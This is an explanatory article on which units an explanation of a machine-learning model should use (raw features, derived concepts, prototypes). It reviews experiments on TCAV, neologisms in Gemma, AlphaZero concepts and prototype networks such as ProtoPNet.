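# The form of cognitive chunks: what units should an explanation of a machine-learning model be built from?

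## The 2017 hypothesis and the experiment on newly defined concepts

In research on interpretable machine learning, a cognitive chunk is a basic unit of an explanation that the reader takes in as one item. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, not from rules a programmer wrote, and the people who rely on it often want to know why it turned down a loan or flagged a scan. An explanation might list the columns of a table that counted most, name a concept such as "unstable income", or point to similar earlier cases. Any choice of unit raises the separate questions of whether people can use it and whether the model actually uses it. The second question concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes.

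Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined the term "cognitive chunks" for this field. They complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by eye, declaring a class of models interpretable because it looked that way and then optimizing within the class. To get evidence, they proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and in each cell a measure of how well people did the task with that method. Factoring the table would reveal a few hidden dimensions that account for which methods help with which tasks. Filling it would be expensive, since every cell needs a trial in a real application, so they also guessed what the dimensions would be. The first dimension they suggested for methods was the form of the cognitive chunks.

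They listed three forms. A raw feature is an input as the model receives it, such as one pixel or one column of a table. A derived feature combines raw features into something meaningful to the reader; their examples are "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases and "chair" for a collection of pixels. A prototype is an example, or part of one, that represents a class, so that an input can be explained by its resemblance to the prototype.

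Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zebra". An explanation built from raw features would be a set of pixels, usually drawn as a heatmap, here over the animal's flank. The reader can see where the evidence is but has to guess what it is, because the same patch contains stripes, a contrast of light and dark, and the outline of a body. An explanation built from derived features might list stripes as strong evidence and four legs and grass as weak evidence. This is easy to understand, but someone has to choose the terms, and a further check is needed to establish that the model computes anything like "stripes". An explanation built from prototypes would show the photograph beside two or three zebras from the training data. Nobody has to name any features, but the reader must work out how the pictures are alike, and the similarity could be the dry grass behind the animals. Later methods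 offer units of all these kinds. For example, TCAV tests for concepts that people name, and prototype networks learn their own examples. Researchers have since added neurons and dictionary features, which come from inside the model and are not on the 2017 list.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished the form of chunks from several other properties of an explanation. Two of these are the number of chunks and their compositionality, meaning whether rules or hierarchies organize them so that the reader handles fewer at a time. Another is how chunks combine, such as whether they do so linearly, and whether they do so monotonically, meaning that more of a feature always pushes the output the same way. The last is how well people understand uncertainty.

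The form and number of chunks are hard to separate because, as the 2017 paper notes, one prototype can hold far more information than one feature. Researchers often measure a model's simplicity by its sparsity, or how few units it uses, but it is unclear how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes. In a loan application dataset with eleven columns, five features amount to five values, while five prototypical applicants amount to fifty-five. Whether a reader handles those applicants as fifty-five items or as five people is a question for psychology.

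The word "chunk" also comes from psychology. In 1956 George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once, and that a single item can be quite large. Nelson Cowan later put the limit nearer to four, according to *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), but Miller's point about the size of items still holds. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with the string CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI, NSA. This grouping only helps people who already know the three agencies. The standard evidence that chunks depend on prior knowledge comes from chess, where experts have chunks only for configurations that occur in games. Chase and Simon found that expert players recall real board positions much better than novices do, and that most of the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random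 (summarized in *Atomic Units of X*, 2026).

Doshi-Velez and Kim noted that a user's experience affects which chunks they have. A clinician, for example, may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases. A specialist can treat as one item what a layperson sees as several, so the best form of chunk for an explanation may well differ from reader to reader.

They sorted the ways of testing such ideas into three kinds. Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can stand in for experts. Typically, participants see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy, such as sparsity, instead of people. They consider a proxy most appropriate after experiments with people have validated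 it. Validation matters here because anyone who uses a simple count of units as the proxy is assuming that a feature and a prototype take the reader equal effort.

### Alien recipes and alien medicines

The experiment that came closest to testing the hypothesis was human-grounded. Lage and Chen ran it with five colleagues at Harvard and Google, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, and gave the fuller account in a technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). Every explanation was a decision set, a list of independent if-then rules. One sample rule, paraphrased, is that if the alien is calm, or is nodding while it is sunny, then it wants spices, or vegetables with grains.

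The experiment used aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In the recipe domain, participants read that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and determined what each liked to eat in various settings. In the clinical domain, the system had determined which drugs suited which symptoms. The logic was identical in both, but mistakes in the clinical domain were meant to feel dangerous. Each question concerned a new alien, so participants could not apply what they had learned about the previous one. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains or which drugs counted as antibiotics.

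Participants did three tasks. In the simulation task, they saw the observations and the rules and had to produce a recommendation. In the verification task, they also saw a recommendation and had to say whether it agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, one observation changed, for example from "hoarse" to "anxious", and they had to say whether this would affect the recommendation's agreement with the rules.

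Separate experiments varied the size of the rule set, the repetition of terms, and the cognitive chunks. The team used "chunk" more narrowly than in 2017, to mean a group of input conditions that can recur in the rules. In the study's forerunner, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), for example, "windy" stood for "checking the news or coughing". When a chunk is explicit, an extra line defines a word like "windy" for the other rules to use, whereas the rules spell out an implicit chunk in full each time. Lage and colleagues gave people rule sets with 1, 3 or 5 chunks, either explicit or implicit, which made 18 questions across the three tasks. Each set had four lines plus one for every explicit chunk, and people had to work through all the chunks to reach the answer. The team predicted that naming the chunks would save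 time.

They recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 150 for each of six experiments (three kinds of variation in two domains). Participants earned $3 for a session of about 19 minutes. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second. They then excluded everyone who could not get a full set of three practice questions right in two attempts, and six more who spent over five minutes on a single question. Of the remaining 367 people, 55 did the chunk experiment in the clinical domain and 62 did it in the recipe domain.

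Each added chunk increased response time by about 6 seconds in both domains, averaged over named and implicit chunks. Leaving the chunks implicit saved about 13 seconds in the clinical domain and 8 in the recipe domain, the opposite of what the team had predicted. These times include only correct answers. In the size experiment, an extra line added about one second, and repeated terms had no significant effect. Neither the number of chunks nor their naming significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told people to put accuracy before speed, so that any difficulty would show up in response times. People also rated the task as harder with every added chunk. They found implicit chunks easier to use, but the regression table shows a significant difference only in the clinical domain, while the paper's text reports it in the recipe domain.

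The surprising result about naming appeared in more than one sample. Narayanan and colleagues had recruited 600 people for a version with only the verification task, and there people were about 15 seconds faster with implicit chunks for recipes and 12 seconds faster for medicines. Accuracy in the clinical domain even rose slightly with the number of chunks. The researchers wondered whether harder material makes people think more slowly and carefully.

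Lage and colleagues suggest that naming chunks slowed people down because the definitions made the rules harder to scan, or because people prefer to work out an answer in one long line rather than two short ones. The extra length alone seems too small to explain the delay. The named versions had three more lines on average, which at one second per line would account for 3 of the 8 or 13 extra seconds, although this is a rough sum across experiments with different participants. Each named chunk also appeared only twice in the rules, so readers had little chance to reuse it once they had learned it. Lage and colleagues wanted follow-up studies with more reuse and with familiar concepts.

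Familiarity seems the more important of the two. "Windy" as a word for coughing is not a chunk in Miller's sense, because participants have to learn it during the experiment, whereas CIA saves effort because people learned it years ago. Earlier work fits this reading. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people could recognize sometimes made simulation faster. The 2019 result is good evidence that new vocabulary takes effort to use, but much weaker evidence about a derived feature like "chair".

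The experiment has other limits. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, with one decision set for each combination of conditions, so an oddity in a single set could affect the estimates. The rules were not derived from a model, so the experiment did not test faithfulness. More than half of the recruits failed the screening, and most of those who remained were North Americans under 50. They were not selected for expertise in any field, although such explanations are usually intended for expert users.

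The study varied the number and naming of chunks but included no prototypes to compare with features, so it left open Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 hypothesis about form. Defining a new unit from raw ones and then explaining in terms of that unit was their example of compositionality, a separate item on their list.

### Later experiments that change the unit

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, February 2026) tested grouping again, with a more favorable result. The experiment taught 99 people to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Participants saw two examples per domain with an explanation, then judged six new cases without one. Some explanations gave every detail. Others merged details that made no difference to the outcome into an unnamed group such as "water or mud" (clustering), removed details that were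 the same in every case, or did both. Clustering raised accuracy over the full explanations, and clustering with removal also cut answer times. Participants' confidence did not change.

The unnamed groups resemble the implicit chunks of 2019, and they again helped people. But a reader who sees "water or mud" also learns that mud would do, which a reader who sees only "water" may not, and that extra information could explain some of the gain. The evidence is also thin. The participant groups ranged from 15 to 44 people (the reported sizes add up to 97, not 99), and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). No participant saw a familiar word such as "wet" in place of the list, which was the test Lage and colleagues had asked for.

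Studies of decision-making have compared features and examples more directly. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people accept or reject loan requests with the help of a model. Some saw a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the model's prediction. Others saw the three most similar past applications, a rule, or a set of counterfactuals, which are altered applications that would have changed the prediction. Two control groups got no explanation. Cau and Spano expected the bar chart to give the best accuracy, but it did not. Counterfactuals seemed to help most, although participants found them harder to understand.

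This comparison varies the number of values shown as well as their form, which repeats the 2017 puzzle. Each application had eleven attributes, so the bar chart showed eleven contributions, while three similar applications showed thirty-three values. Cau and Spano also scored decisions against the true outcome of the loan, and a person can do well on that measure without knowing how the model works.

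Such gains need not come from the content of the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an earlier study of people trying to spot deceptive texts and finds that two similar examples improved decisions, as did heatmaps over the influential words, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Without the random heatmaps, the study would have seemed to support both examples and highlighted words as units of explanation.

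In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people heatmaps, concept scores and prototypes for a bird image classifier, a setup close to the zebra example. But they were studying interactivity, and their statistics compare static displays with ones that people could filter or edit. The result closest to a finding about form is that the static concept explanations confused 16 of the 24 participants. Some of that confusion came from the display, which struck through any concept absent from the picture. One participant understood the strikethrough only after editing the bird.

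Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models instead of people to predict a model's output from its explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that a language model can make this prediction without using the explanation. A score obtained that way does not show which unit would have helped a person.

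## Concepts named by people: TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how sensitive a trained model's output is to a derived feature that a person chooses, such as "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They describe an interpretation as a function from the model's vector space to a human one. The model's axes are the numbers it works with, such as pixel values and activations, and the human axes are concepts, which nobody has fully listed. They looked for a linear function and did not expect it to account for everything in the model or to cover every human concept.

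To find out whether stripes matter when a network labels a photo "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. As few as 30 pictures per concept were enough in one test, and the pictures need not come from the training data. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier finds a flat boundary between them in the space of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

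The next step uses photos of zebras. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for photo x, let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for "zebra", and let v be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The photo's sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative

S = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move slightly in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photos for which S is positive.

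Suppose the layer has only two activations and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). For four zebra photos, the gradients ∇h are (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (−1, 2) and (0.5, −1). The first photo gives S = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and the others give 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so the first photo counts the same as the second, although its sensitivity is ten times as high.

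Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two random ones, so a single score means little. The analyst repeats the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and uses a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. *α-TCAV* (2026) explains that scores near 1 indicate a mostly positive influence, scores near 0 a mostly negative one, and 0.5 is neutral. In the example, a different random set might change the CAV to (0.28, 0.96), which would make the second photo's sensitivity −0.2 and lower the score to 0.5. In one layer of a real classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras, and the test correctly rejected the result.

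Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. Some results made sense, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines. Others revealed biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the training labels did not include gender.

### A test with captions

The plausibility of such results is weak evidence that they are faithful, so Kim and colleagues built a case in which they roughly knew the answer. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. They trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions. With no noise, the caption always named the right class, and with 30% noise, a random word replaced it in three pictures out of ten. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested each network on pictures without captions.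 If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the picture.

TCAV scores for the "image" and "caption" concepts closely matched this approximate ground truth. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the image concept scored high in all of them. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the image concept's score rose too.

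The study also tested saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how much each pixel matters to the output, on the same networks. Fifty people on Mechanical Turk each judged one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise. Each person did six tasks, one for every combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task they saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were. They correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

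This result is damaging for those two kinds of map, but it does not compare how well readers understand pixels and concepts. Crowd workers had to interpret the maps, but they never saw the TCAV scores, which the researchers compared with the ground truth themselves. TCAV also had an easy task, because the researchers had designed the data around the two concepts they tested.

A test closer to real use applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 on photographs of the retina. At grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 also scored high, which fits the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1. The sign was a chunk she already knew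 by name, unlike the invented words in the experiments of Lage and colleagues. But this is one expert's reaction, and the team did not measure whether TCAV improved anyone's decisions.

### The choice of examples

A CAV captures whatever sets its examples apart, which may not be what the analyst intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" CAV, the top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits and ties. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected images that CAVs wrongly matched to a concept, and these suggest that the vector for "building" responds to sky and the one for "car" to roads. The score then attributes to the named concept the influence of things that usually appear with it, a problem that *ICON decomposition* (2026) also describes. Repeating the test 500 times does not help, because only the random pictures change. If all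 the striped examples are animals standing on grass, every one of the 500 CAVs can pick up the grass.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much a CAV depends on the examples used to compute it. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once with pictures from the dataset ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "rock" it was −0.024. Many directions can separate the same examples, so separating them well does not show that a particular direction is the model's concept of a rock. The datasets also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues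 recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data, although few datasets have the necessary labels.

The result also depends on the random pictures, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) points out that their choice is rather arbitrary. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random pictures grows. The TCAV score can still vary, because when a photo's sensitivity is close to zero, a very slight tilt of the vector can change its sign. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) shows that someone can also deliberately overturn TCAV's result by making small changes to the concept examples.

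One remedy is to collect examples automatically. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) generates candidate concepts for each class, cuts out the parts of pictures that show them, and uses only those parts as examples, which removes much of the background. Its CAV is the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples, which is less sensitive to outliers than a trained classifier. The paper also proposes checking whether the vector points the same way as the activations of new examples of the concept, and whether it points in a direction that raises the score of the class. A low result on the second check could mean either that the vector is poor or that the model does not use the concept.

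### Sensitivity and use

Even a good CAV doesn't show whether the model relies on the concept, because the derivative only measures the effect of a tiny change to the current activations. The zebra score might rise with a little more stripe even though the model would still label the image a zebra without any stripes. Or the model might depend on stripes but already have as much evidence from them as it can use, so that adding more changes nothing and S is close to zero.

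Ramaswamy and colleagues raised another doubt by showing that the concepts in an explanation can be harder to learn than the class they explain. If a model recognized a bathtub first and inferred a bathroom from it, bathtubs should be the easier of the two to recognize. The team trained simple classifiers to recognize labelled concepts from a network's features, then compared their performance with the original model's performance on its classes. On a normalized measure of precision, the median concept reached 7.6% and the median scene class 37.5%. One explanation of "bathroom" listed toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. That explanation came from a method other than TCAV, but the objection applies to any method that takes its concepts from a labelled dataset. The team acknowledges that a model may not use a concept even if it is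 easy to learn, but difficulty in learning a concept is evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that sensitivity cannot establish whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for an output, so they erase concepts from the activations. They look for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when everything else is erased, and minimal sets whose removal changes it. For some photos that a model correctly labelled "ship", keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the label, and for some deer photos "forest" was enough. Both concepts describe the surroundings, and a user would want to know that the model relies on them. The method still depends on a vocabulary that people supply, and in practice erasing one concept can alter the strength of others.

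Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, measure the probability of sufficiency. This is the probability that adding a concept to an input would produce a certain output, given that the input lacks the concept and does not already get that output. Calculating it requires a causal model of how the concepts affect one another and a way to turn a changed list of concepts back into an image, so the result depends on the assumptions behind both. They require explanations to be both understandable and faithful, but warn that these goals can diverge because readers may find an explanation clearer when it confirms what they already believed.

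A more radical answer is to build faithfulness into the model. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) designed *FaCT*, an image classifier in which the contributions of the concepts add up exactly to the score for each class. In one example, "yellow" accounts for 4.3% of the score for "school bus". But the concepts are directions learned without labels, so users cannot choose them, which is the defining feature of TCAV. The method also cannot explain an existing model built in the ordinary way.

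### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether people can use explanations made of many concepts. Some existing methods use more than a thousand. The team recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk. In the explanations, each concept raised or lowered a class's score. Participants marked which concepts were present in a photo, the interface added up the scores, and participants then chose which of four classes the model had predicted. One group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

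| Explanation | Median seconds per photo | Concepts recognized | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 | n/a | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of those present, but the predictions hardly changed. In the concept groups, the prediction was the class with the highest total, given the concepts the person marked. The researchers used only photos for which correct marks would have led to the right answer, so the errors came from mistakes in recognizing concepts.

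The team recommends a limit of 32 concepts, based more on people's preferences than on any sudden drop in performance. When people could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and were told how often each was correct, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. The limit is far above the capacity of working memory, presumably because people can read a list one entry at a time while the interface calculates the sum.

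The last row is relevant to the 2017 hypothesis because it compares derived features with examples. The concepts' advantage of three to five percentage points is small compared with the standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, and people took longer when using concepts. The groups also had different tasks, since people given example images had nothing to mark.

### Concepts without a word

A person can collect examples only of a concept they already have, so TCAV cannot reveal one that exists only in the model. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin new words for such concepts, because familiar words can mislead. In 2017 researchers found a unit in a language model whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit matches the human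 idea of sentiment, whereas a new word would remind readers that the two probably differ.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that a longer description in existing words might serve instead of a new word, but they compare this to describing a house every time instead of saying "house", which would also rule out compounds like "houseboat". As with Miller's chunks, a new word saves effort only once people know it, and they accept that learners must be able to grasp the new concept.

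Researchers tried the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added new words to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. The training data paired responses that fit the concept with responses that did not. Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model, length and variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The word for variety raised that chance sharply.

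A third word went in the other direction and stood for what Gemma rates as a good response. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely good" using the new word, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good". Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. People can learn something about the model's standards from this, although the gap in ratings is modest.

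Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues followed up in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) by training words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples. The team then asked the model what each word meant and put its description into the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap, but the model's first one-word synonym closed only 25%. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for its "single sentence" word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average, and it also shortened those of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team uses "machine-only synonym" for a term like this, which reliably changes what the models do but whose meaning no human reader would guess.

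Researchers can also look for concepts that people have not named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess to a superhuman level, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. As in TCAV, a concept is a vector in a layer's activations, but no person supplies examples of it. When AlphaZero searches ahead, it prefers one line of play to others. The researchers looked for a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible that satisfies v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one.

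They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if positions exemplifying it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept was novel if patterns in AlphaZero's own games reconstructed its vector better than patterns in human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest. Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero's choice of move depends on the vector.

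Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. Their scores, which measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Overall, they rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

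Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Four players are a small sample, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The training may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have tested for this. The researchers used such a control with their computer student but not with the grandmasters.

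One of the concepts shows that a person can learn something that is hard to describe. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that later makes a queen sacrifice work. In another, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers find it hard to say exactly what the positions have in common, but a grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

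## Prototypes: explanation by resemblance to examples

Unlike TCAV, prototypes do not require anyone to name a concept or collect pictures of it, but the reader may notice the wrong likeness between two cases. In 2014 Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah addressed this with the Bayesian Case Model, which sorts data into clusters without using labels. For each cluster, it picks one real item as the prototype and shows which of its features matter by working out a "subspace", the set of features that best characterize the cluster. In a cluster of chili recipes, the prototype might be one recipe and the subspace its chili powder and cumin, but not its salt, which most savoury dishes contain.

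Kim, Rudin and Shah gave 24 people the ingredients of new recipes and asked which cluster each recipe belonged to, 384 questions in all. They described each cluster from the Bayesian Case Model by its prototype's ingredients, and each cluster from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method for finding topics in text, by its most typical ingredients. People answered correctly 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA. The lists were equally long, so this comparison largely avoids the 2017 puzzle of how to count a prototype against features. But each method formed its own clusters, so some of the difference may come from cleaner clusters rather than better descriptions. Participants also saw the prototypes without their subspaces, so the experiment did not test whether marking the important features helps.

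### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built prototypes into an image classifier called ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). Its prototypes are parts of pictures, such as a head or a wing, and it learns them from photos labelled only by species.

An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photo into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells, or patches, holds a list of several hundred numbers that describes roughly one region of the photo. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, and a prototype is a list of the same length as a patch, so the network can measure the distance between them. The similarity between a photo and a prototype p is

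g = max over patches z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. The score uses only the closest patch, so it measures how strongly the part appears somewhere in the photo.

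Training adjusts the prototypes and the patches together. One penalty pulls at least one patch of every training photo towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes the photo's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The resulting prototypes are lists of numbers that may not correspond to any picture, so the next step replaces each one with the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species. The explanation can then show a piece of a real bird. Finally, the network learns the weights it uses to sum the similarities into a score for each species. Training pushes the weights that link a prototype to other species towards zero.

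Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker. These are three of the prototypes for that species:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| A third part | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |

The three prototypes shown for the red-bellied woodpecker contribute 16.929 points, just over half of that species' total of 32.736. The three shown for the red-cockaded woodpecker contribute 2.565, 2.318 and 2.079 points, and that species' total is 16.886. The network correctly classifies the bird as a red-bellied woodpecker, the species with the higher total.

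ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes, and with two of the six underlying networks it was higher. The explanation is also faithful by construction in one respect, because the points in the table decide the classification, whereas a TCAV score is measured on a finished model. But the distances depend on the activations of an ordinary convolutional network, so a reader learns that the model scored two heads as close but not why. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds an explanation of each prototype, such as whether its colour or its shape matters more. The box that ProtoPNet draws around a part is also only a rough guide, since the patch can depend on pixels outside the box.

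### Resemblance to the model and to people

A reader can follow "this looks like that" only if patches that are close for the network look alike to a person, and patches that look alike to a person are close for the network. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that both conditions can fail. They took photos in which ProtoPNet matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head to a head, and changed some pixels by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale, too little for a person to see. In one photo, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before, and still named the right species.

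That experiment required deliberate tampering, but their second one imitates an accident that could easily happen when training photos come from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photos of 100 of the 200 species as JPEGs and trained new networks on the mixture. When they tested the networks on photos of those 100 species, the similarity scores were much lower for the uncompressed originals than for the compressed versions, although the two look almost the same. The networks were using the compression as evidence for the species, but the explanation showed a part of a bird. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototypes are useful. Training on altered images made the scores more stable but reduced accuracy somewhat.

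In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether such explanations help people. (This is Sunnie Kim, not the Been Kim of TCAV.) They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 people in total, covering two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet, and two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, the model checks whether a prototype is present in the photo and branches accordingly, until it reaches a species. The tree for birds had 511 decision nodes, so participants were shown most of the model's path and made only the last two decisions themselves.

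In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions with explanations and picked the correct one. The researchers left out the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. With ProtoPNet, people believed 73.2% of the correct predictions in the agreement task, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they judged 53.6% of predictions correctly, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The same people scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree, so decision trees themselves were not the obstacle.

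When the model was right, people picked its prediction in the distinction task 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, which produces heatmaps, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. Each method explained its own model through its own interface, so the differences may not come from the form of explanation alone. Still, the results count against the idea that examples are automatically easier to use. ProtoPNet sessions also took almost twice as long as GradCAM sessions, 13.6 minutes against 6.9.

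Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the region that the model had matched to it. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues used rank correlations and found −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, neither significant (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12). They treat a negative correlation as a sign of agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the best match. The ProtoPNet result is weak evidence of a gap between human and model similarity ratings, because those p-values are consistent with about ten data points, too few to rule out a real link.

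Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticized the design of HIVE in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. HIVE divided the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, whereas ProtoPNet uses those values and weighs all the classes together. HIVE also relied on fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently, and marked regions with rectangles, which can cover more than the region the model responded to. Their own experiments, also on Mechanical Turk, covered seven methods and three datasets. They outlined the region exactly and mostly asked people to choose between pairs, with "both" and "none" as further options.

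People accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes as showing a relevant part of the subject. But they judged the prototype and the matched region to be similar in only 40.41% of cases, and the figure for TesNet, the best method, was 42.98%. A better experimental design therefore led to much the same conclusion about resemblance as HIVE. In a third experiment, people guessed ProtoPNet's decision correctly 96.01% of the time. But the display listed the ten most active prototypes with a class number and a confidence level for each, so a participant could find the answer by comparing the numbers without looking at the birds.

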